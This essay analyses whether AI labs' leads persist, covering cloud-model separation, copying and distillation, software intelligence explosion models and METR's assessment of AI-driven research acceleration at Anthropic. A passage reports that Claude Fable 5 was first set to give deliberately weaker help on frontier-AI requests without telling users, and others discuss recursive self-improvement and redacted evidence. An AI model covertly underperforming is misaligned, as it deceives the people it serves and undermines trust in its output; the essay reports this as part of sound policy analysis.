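A software surge could be over before anyone builds many new data centres. If AI systems do the research, a lab's research effort depends on how many of them and how many experiments it can run, and both depend on its share of existing chips. Korinek and Vipra think the resulting feedback loop could keep widening the leading lab's lead, as long as progress does not get harder too quickly. A lab that starts the surge with more compute benefits more from that loop.

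The following example uses invented numbers. A pool of compute contains 120 units. In one case, an integrated firm uses 60 units for its own lab and rents 30 to each of two rivals. In the other, an independent cloud company sells the same pool on equal terms to all three labs, and each buys 40. The leading lab reaches the threshold for automated AI research three months before its rivals. Before the threshold, every lab makes one month of progress per calendar month. After it, a lab makes one month of progress per calendar month for every five units it has.

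| | Integrated firm | Equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute | 60 units | 40 units |
| Each rival's compute | 30 units | 40 units |
| Leader's speed after the threshold | 12 times the old pace | 8 times |
| Rival's speed after the threshold | 6 times | 8 times |
| Capability gap after 3 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| Capability gap after 9 months | 72 months | 24 months |

With equal shares, the rivals are still three months behind, and during the surge those three months amount to two years of ordinary progress. But the gap stops growing. With the integrated firm, by contrast, a rival needs another twelve months to reach the level the leader had at month nine.

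The example also shows the value of acting early. Suppose the integrated firm keeps its half until month nine and a court then equalises the shares. From that point all three labs move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 72 months. Had the same remedy been in place from the start, the gap would have stayed at 24 months.

These results depend on research speed being proportional to compute. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, and the integrated leader still moves twelve times as fast as before, the gap after nine months is about 57 months with the integrated firm and 29 with equal shares. The advantage of separation is smaller in this case but still large. Most of that advantage disappears if scarce compute hardly slows research.

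Equal shares also make the leader run a third more slowly than it would inside the integrated firm. A government that believes it is racing China may not accept that. Korinek and Vipra warn that competing developers may also cut corners on safety to get ahead. If AI becomes dangerous enough, they write, governments may have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

### Where the other labs would come from

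The illustration assumes three labs that could all reach the threshold within three months of one another. Separation would not create any of these labs, and newcomers would struggle to fill the gap. FutureSearch forecast when six well-funded startups would first have a frontier model, which it defines as one in the top five on a recognised index or one that independent experts judge to be comparable. The median dates run from April 2031 for Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. The ranges are very wide, and Safe Superintelligence's begins in November 2027. But the largest median forecast for compute at the end of 2028 is 0.9 gigawatts, for Thinking Machines, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI is aiming for.

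Another startup, Reflection AI, rents its compute for $150 million a month at SpaceX's Colossus 2, which was built to train the competing Grok models. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. In a surge like the one above, SpaceX could take the chips back in about the time it takes a rival to reach the threshold.

Some kinds of separation could make entry even harder. According to FutureSearch, Nvidia provided $5 billion of Safe Superintelligence's roughly $8 billion in funding, along with priority access to its next generation of chips. One rule on AI Now's list would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would have blocked that investment. Separating clouds from models would affect entry less directly, though startups also rely on partnerships with Google's cloud. In the near term, separation would therefore have to work mainly by giving existing labs a fairer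 share.

### Whether separation would move any chips

The main objection to this view is that separation does not by itself reallocate any chips. On the day after a split, the former in-house lab could sign a ten-year contract for the same 60 units it used before. The lab would have a new owner, but its two rivals would still have 30 units each. A supplier can also favor a customer without sharing an owner with it. During a shortage, the chip manufacturer TSMC gave priority to Apple because Apple was a very good customer, and Apple reportedly took all of TSMC's capacity for what were then its most advanced chips.

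The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a discouraging precedent. It was meant to promote competition, but Wheeler describes in a Brookings essay how financial and technological forces kept favouring large firms, which could bundle services and use profits from one to subsidise another.

Narechania and Sitaraman accept much of this. They point out that a separated platform can still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices, so they would add rules requiring equal access and public, uniform pricing. Separation makes those rules easier to enforce, because a cloud company with no lab of its own has less reason to evade them. They also suggest a public cloud, which would give smaller developers an alternative to the private platforms.

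Their reply works better for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. Over several years, equal prices stop an integrated firm from financing its lab with its rivals' payments, and the rivals can use the savings to order more chips. During a surge, equal prices may not help much, because the leading lab can earn more from each chip and so outbid everyone else at the posted price. To guarantee each lab 40 units, a regulator would have to cap the share that any one lab can use. A cap would work whether or not the lab and the cloud had the same owner.

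A limit on long contracts would stop the largest lab from locking in its old share, but a long lease would protect a smaller lab like Reflection from losing its chips during a surge. A sensible rule would probably restrict large exclusive deals and leave smaller labs free to reserve capacity for years ahead.

The remedy lag, which affects how early a separation would have to happen, has to include the time rivals need to raise money, order chips and get data centres running, as well as the time until ownership changes. If rivals need two years, then after a split completed one year before the surge, most of the chips would still have the same users when the surge began, even though their owner had changed.

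## The view that leads fade without a breakup

The timing of a breakup matters only if the leading company would otherwise keep its lead. Some scholars expect rivals to catch up anyway, because copying an AI model costs far less than inventing one. If they are right, a breakup is unnecessary in a slow takeoff, but it is unnecessary in a fast one only if rivals can also keep up with a leader whose AI does its research.

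Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues for ordinary competition, mainly in response to Narechania and Sitaraman, who want regulators to act early. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Narechania had argued that AI may be one because the high fixed cost of training favours the company with the most customers.

### Why following is cheap

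Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs have to be compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5, about $5 billion to run its models for users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. A second company could also spend $1 billion on training and still have a viable business. That would change if training costs kept tripling every year, as in the estimate Korinek and Vipra cite, and revenue didn't keep up.

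A follower also pays less than the leader did. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. On that trend, matching the leader's model costs about 60% of the original price after six months, a quarter after sixteen months and an eighth after two years. They write that railroads would not have been an especially harmful natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

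They add that doubling AI performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company with much less compute isn't far behind in performance. For example, if performance grew with the tenth root of compute, doubling it would take 1,024 times as much compute, and a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI has such costs too, and that with the research done, anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. But V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4,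 so the example shows how little it costs to match a model that is nearly two years old. Goldstein and Salib also say that developers of freely downloadable models regularly trail the frontier by six months. At that distance, the eight-month trend alone saves a follower about 40%.

Another worry is that the company with the most users collects the most data, which improves its model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this loop has become weak. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends on how many good practice problems and simulated environments a company's engineers can build. This helps followers in ordinary times, because they can hire engineers more easily than acquire hundreds of millions of users.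 In a software surge, it could help the leader instead. If AI can do the engineers' work, the company with the best AI builds the best environments, which improve its AI further even if it gains no customers.

The best historical evidence for this view is Google. In 2017 it invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and its own industrial-scale computing. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. So owning every layer did not guarantee a lead, at least over several years of ordinary progress. But both companies took money from large technology companies, and Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes might have blocked some of it.

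### What they conclude for antitrust

Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to keep them trying but can still profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib argue that in AI, a few leading companies may earn high profits for some months before followers compete those profits away. They consider price and quality regulation especially harmful because it would require the government to predict where AI is going, which even leading experts disagree about. They also doubt that government-funded competitors would add much when private investment is already enormous.

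They do not examine structural separation as a remedy. They also leave out vertical integration, the ownership of several layers by one firm, because they find its effects on market power hard to predict. Google, for example, became a challenger to Nvidia by designing its own chips. That is a fair reason for caution about splitting firms by a fixed rule, but it doesn't settle whether a cloud company could deny compute to rival developers.

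The essay does not consider a software surge either. It describes a future in which world output grows by 10% a year for two decades, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, and competition holds their profit margins to about 1%. At that rate output doubles in a little over seven years, which is too slow to count as a takeoff by Christiano's definition. Goldstein and Salib still describe the four companies as immensely powerful. Price competition can protect customers without determining who holds power.

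### Concentration at each layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the layers of the AI stack are, using the index that American antitrust agencies use for mergers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one firm's share as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

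| Market, July 2026 | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one AI chip | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
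| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

These figures partly support Goldstein and Salib. Most separation proposals would split models from cloud, the two least concentrated layers. The near monopolies belong to a Taiwanese and a Dutch company, and Akimitsu argues that export controls and industrial policy can affect them but American antitrust cannot.

But the index covers only one layer at a time. If Amazon sold its Nova models to a new owner, every company's share in both markets could stay the same, leaving both indexes unchanged. So neither a low score nor a high one can show whether separation would work.

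Another weakness of the index for models is that it comes from a single day's data on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu calls the index a proxy. Chinese models with downloadable weights had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, but that figure leaves out the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT directly.

The index misses the quantities that matter most in a surge. A company that kept its best model for its own research would gain no market share from that model, however far ahead the company was. The cloud index counts revenue, so it misses chips that a company reserves for its own lab. Neither index measures how long a rival would need to catch up.

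Akimitsu also calculates the index by the developers' home country. Frontier model production scores around 500 by firm but above 5,000 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. Many of the companies that might catch up with an American leader are therefore in China, and the US government has reasons to hold them back.

### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI systems that improve themselves could lock in America's lead over China. The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that a lead would last. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The rival would have the better model and would have spent far less, since it never paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

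The timing is less favourable to the rival than the costs are. Suppose OpenAI releases GPT-8 two months after finishing it, and building GPT-9 takes six months with GPT-8's help. OpenAI finishes GPT-9 six months after finishing GPT-8, and a rival with the same compute, which has to wait for the release, finishes two months later. To draw level, the rival must do six months' work in four, which takes 50% more compute if speed is proportional to compute. The money it saved on GPT-7 and GPT-8 could ordinarily pay for that, but during a surge there may be no spare chips to buy.

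The leader could also keep its best model for internal use and sell only weaker general models, narrow tools or finished products that its AI has made. It could also cap how much outsiders can use, since running a whole staff of AI researchers takes a lot of computing. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos, which it withheld from general use until June 2026 (Shen 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). It has since been more open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, states that the public model has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. Rivals can therefore buy access to Anthropic's latest model, apart from the uses it blocks.

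One of those blocked uses has been the development of competing AI. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade it, but a follower can ignore a contract. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, the company added software that detects requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable passes these requests to a weaker Claude model and tells the user. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack its safeguards.

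At first Anthropic did this in secret. Under the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would deliberately give less effective help without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and within a day Anthropic made the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some critics thought Anthropic was using safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its top model for AI research while denying that use to others, which would widen the gap between them.

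Governments can also shut followers out. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The suspension was temporary, and Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, as described in AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*.

### Copying, theft and lost sales

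Rivals can get around restrictions of this kind by training their own models on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) state that Chinese companies doing this need significantly less time and money to develop a frontier model. Distillation works against a leader that sells its model with restrictions, but not against one that doesn't let outsiders use the model, because rivals then have no answers to copy.

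Theft works in both cases, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its restrictions. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly capable state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but does not think such states are currently prioritizing this. Theft would do little for American competitors, and a thief would still need chips, which the Chinese laboratory in *AI 2027* lacks.

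A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up sales, which its investors may not tolerate for long. Goldman notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public just over a week after it filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic attributed the release to its new safeguards, and the timing alone does not prove that money drove it.

The argument that a leader will release its model to avoid losing sales is much weaker against selective restrictions. Anthropic estimated that the original, hidden version of its restriction would affect about 0.03% of Fable's traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those customers may pay more than most, but a company that refuses rival labs while serving nearly everyone else loses little revenue. So lost sales may explain why a leader would release a model, but not why it would let rivals use it in the way that matters most.

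### What the view needs in a fast takeoff

Followers can keep up during a surge only if their delay shrinks about as fast as progress speeds up. The capability gap is that delay multiplied by the speed-up. If AI makes research ten times faster, the six-month delay that Goldstein and Salib consider harmless becomes a gap of 60 months of ordinary progress. To keep the gap at six months of ordinary progress, followers would have to be only about 18 days behind. With a twofold speed-up, they could be three months behind.

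A delay of 18 days is possible if companies release each new model almost as soon as they have it, or if copying becomes much faster. The follower would have AI help too, and better algorithms, once known, would make models cheaper to reproduce. But Epoch's eight-month trend comes from a field in which methods spread through papers, staff moves and released models. A company that made most of its discoveries internally with AI could keep more of them secret. Even with the leader's methods, a follower would need enough chips to use them. A leader that owned its rivals' cloud could still slow them down, so this view depends on the question that Goldstein and Salib set aside.

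The view would be refuted for fast takeoffs if one company's AI made its research several times faster while its closest rivals stayed just as many months behind. Measurements of the gaps between labs could show this. An earlier warning would be a leader that, without losing many customers, used its best model internally for longer before release or blocked rival labs from using it for AI research. For slow takeoffs, evidence against the view could be a commercially important model that no follower had matched after two or three years.

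Separation would not stop a developer from keeping its best model to itself, so a rule on access could do more to shorten the delay. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard described such a rule for people who want to slow self-improving AI. It would bar the lab with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier AI work but let everyone else do so. Howard does not want to slow AI down and would rather spread that ability widely. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to know what a lab's unreleased models can do and what its staff use them for.

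## How fast AI research could speed itself up

How far a rival falls behind during a surge depends on how much AI speeds up the leader's research, a figure the examples so far have assumed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good implicitly assumed the process could repeat, with each AI building the next. But the process could still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

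### When progress feeds on itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stays the same. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets a lab run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, which adds research effort. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort.

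Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, the doubled effort is enough for 1.2 more doublings, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, it is enough for only 0.8 of a doubling, and each round of improvement takes longer than the last.

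Davidson's follow-up work on the same model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a formula for the timing:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p accounts for the effort lost when many researchers work in parallel and share the same chips. The table below sets p to 0.5 for illustration. It assumes that software used to double every three months and now doubles eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The values of r are 1 and the bottom, middle and top of Forethought's range.

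| r | Second doubling takes | Eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19 days | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 1.2 | 10.8 days | 6.4 days |
| 3.6 | 8.9 days | 22 hours |

If r were above 1 and the model had no other constraints, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought therefore adds a ceiling and lowers r a little with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

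Eth and Davidson estimate r from historical data. If software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r is software's growth rate divided by the workforce's. If software doubled every six months and the workforce every nine, r would be 1.5. If the workforce instead doubled every four months, r would be about 0.67.

There is a fair amount of data on the software half of this ratio, though the results vary widely. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and every four months for systems that play Go. For language models, Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's eight-month trend, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model has halved faster, about every 3.6 months, but some of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months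 for both training and running efficiency. They conclude that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

The weak point of the estimate is that it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. Labs were also buying far more chips for experiments over the same years, so some of the progress credited to the added researchers may have come from the added chips. If research surged while the number of chips stayed fixed, that help would be gone. Forethought's later estimate adjusts r for this and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, but the size of both adjustments is largely a matter of judgement.

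### How large a surge the simulation predicts

The Forethought simulation begins on the day a company deploys AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's cognitive labour by 900. The simulation assumes that the company's compute stays constant from then on, and that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe, to understand them or to assess legal risk. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

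| Parameter | Values used | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes at the start | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Mostly researchers' opinions, plus a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Historical data, then adjusted by judgement |
| How far software can improve before it reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | A comparison with how efficiently humans learn, plus guesswork |

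Forethought runs the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. Forethought considers a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year out of reach without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

In the model, half of normal progress comes from software and half from more compute. Since compute is now fixed, software must improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. As a rough check on which assumption matters most, the table compares the simulation with a much simpler calculation in which the initial speed-up lasts unchanged, with no feedback and no ceiling.

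| Progress at the recent pace | Simulation | Initial speed-up held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within a year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within a year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | about 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop adds almost nothing to the one-year results, presumably because the runs that slow down cancel out the ones that accelerate. Those results come mainly from the assumed initial speed-up. But the loop roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, a burst that would leave a court no time to act.

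The initial speed-up is also the parameter with the least data behind it. In one survey, five AI researchers thought that automation of this kind would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Forethought calls the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in its exact numbers.

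Forethought estimates about a 20% chance of a surge faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. In a sceptical 2025 argument that Forethought cites, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software surge would last for more than one tenfold gain in algorithms. A tenfold gain is about one year of progress at the recent rate of growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software).

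### Whether chips would hold research back

A lab with 900 times the cognitive labour still has to test its ideas, and tests need chips. If the chips are already busy, most of the new ideas will wait in a queue. This is the main technical objection to a software surge, and economists describe it with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one input to production can stand in for another. In a standard formula, research output R depends on labour L and compute C:

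R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight on labour. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for missing chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping. With equal weights and compute held fixed, multiplying labour by 900 gives very different results:

| σ | Research output rises by a factor of |
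|---|---|
| 2 | about 240 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

The Forethought simulation assumes that σ is exactly 1. If it is actually 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research output, and no surge would follow until the lab got more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, which doesn't adjust compute for the size of the best models, labour and compute are substitutes, so a surge on existing chips is possible. In the "frontier experiments" version, which does adjust for it, they are complements, which would prevent a surge.

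The versions define an experiment differently. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a lab whose chips have multiplied can run many more experiments. If they can learn it only by testing at close to full scale, each experiment needs more chips as models grow, and the lab can run far fewer than its chip purchases suggest. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which version is right. None of the companies had anything like 900 times as much labour as before with the same chips, so any estimate from this period has to extrapolate well beyond the data.

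Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep doing so during a surge. A lab might then run more experiments each month on the same hardware, provided the experiments can stay the same size while the software improves. If the lab needs to test each idea on its latest and largest model, it uses the saved compute to make that model better, and the number of experiments barely changes. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

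Eth and Davidson also consider training time, since each new generation of AI could take months to train however quickly researchers find improvements. A lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of enlarging models. When Forethought changed its simulation so that part of the progress went to shorter training runs, the broad result held. The AI Futures Project, however, lowered its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff when it added retraining time.

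### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Until late 2026 there was little evidence for this argument from inside a leading lab. On 5 November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of frontier models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

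Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The evidence that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

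That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes progress at the top harder to measure.

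METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, the acceleration is modest enough that ordinary variation between model generations could explain a good part of it.

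Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the usual rate of progress before and after, but the internal models don't fit that pattern. Outsiders who follow product launches would therefore have underestimated the acceleration, which is a problem for a regulator who plans to act when public evidence appears.

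### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

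Individual researchers report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. One employee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

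It makes sense that a large speed-up for researchers should produce a small one for the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, works backwards from the doubling in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The steps are:

1. Overall progress is the product of better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
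2. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The faster pace also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the required increase in labour is higher, perhaps 10 times.

The answer is close to what employees reported, although Cotra stresses that it could be much higher or lower. The agreement isn't strong evidence, since METR treated the polls as very loose.

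In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is at 3 in January 2027. Cotra's estimate from the first step, 2 to 3 in October 2026, would put Anthropic roughly on that schedule or a little ahead of it. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project had estimated that events were running behind the scenario. Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of it.

The result also bears on the dispute about compute bottlenecks. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research output, so AI could not have caused a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms. If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, a bottleneck that severe looks unlikely, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew faster than before. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a bottleneck appears at a 5-fold or 10-fold speed-up.

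Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone weighing a surge, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which someone would need to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR also reports that the redacted evidence often had several plausible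 interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily end the argument.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

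Expected progress counts toward the threshold as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet it through a forecast. Meeting it would not prove that progress had already doubled. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

A government waiting for a signal that AI research is speeding itself up could receive it months late. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought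 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

### What models still do badly

METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The remaining weakness seems to be judgement. Anthropic writes that Claude does well on clearly specified experiments, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals in engineering and research.

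The company compares this with how its employees gain responsibility. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on.

METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and a lab has many of these, such as writing code for experiments, fixing bugs and running tests. A model that is weak at deciding what to investigate can still save a researcher most of the working day. But Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Brinsa adds that even when an experiment gives a clear result, someone has to choose the next one, which is often harder.

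How much the remaining human work limits a surge depends on how large a share of it AI can take over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for this. Let L be the amount of human labour, α the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ the ease with which progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, here below 1. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed

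L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 4 times what the humans could do alone. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. So a few tasks that only people can do, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, may severely limit research for a while and then suddenly stop limiting it. A lab could show fairly steady gains for a year or two and then speed up sharply, with little warning, when its models learn to do the last few tasks.

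Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation and expects Claude to lead research at the company by mid-2027 and to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He assumes that Claude's judgement will improve as steadily as its more easily measured skills have. Anthropic still finds gaps in that judgement, which gives some reason to doubt his assumption.

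### From a doubled pace to a surge

If the pace of AI progress doubles once, it could keep accelerating or level off at the faster pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. People had developed those models, which gave many researchers a new method to exploit, and progress sped up without AI needing to improve itself.

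Changes in the pace from here would be more informative than its level today. Because ideas get harder to find, AI must help researchers more each month just to keep the pace at twice the old one. If Anthropic's progress were still at about twice the old pace a year from now, with human hiring and compute growing as before, AI's growing help would be roughly offsetting the harder ideas, as in the case where r is 1. A rise to three or four times the old pace would be much stronger evidence of a surge. A fall back towards 1.3 times would suggest that AI had sped up the easy parts of the work and had few left to speed up. With a confidence interval as wide as METR's, though, a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 times could go unnoticed for several months.

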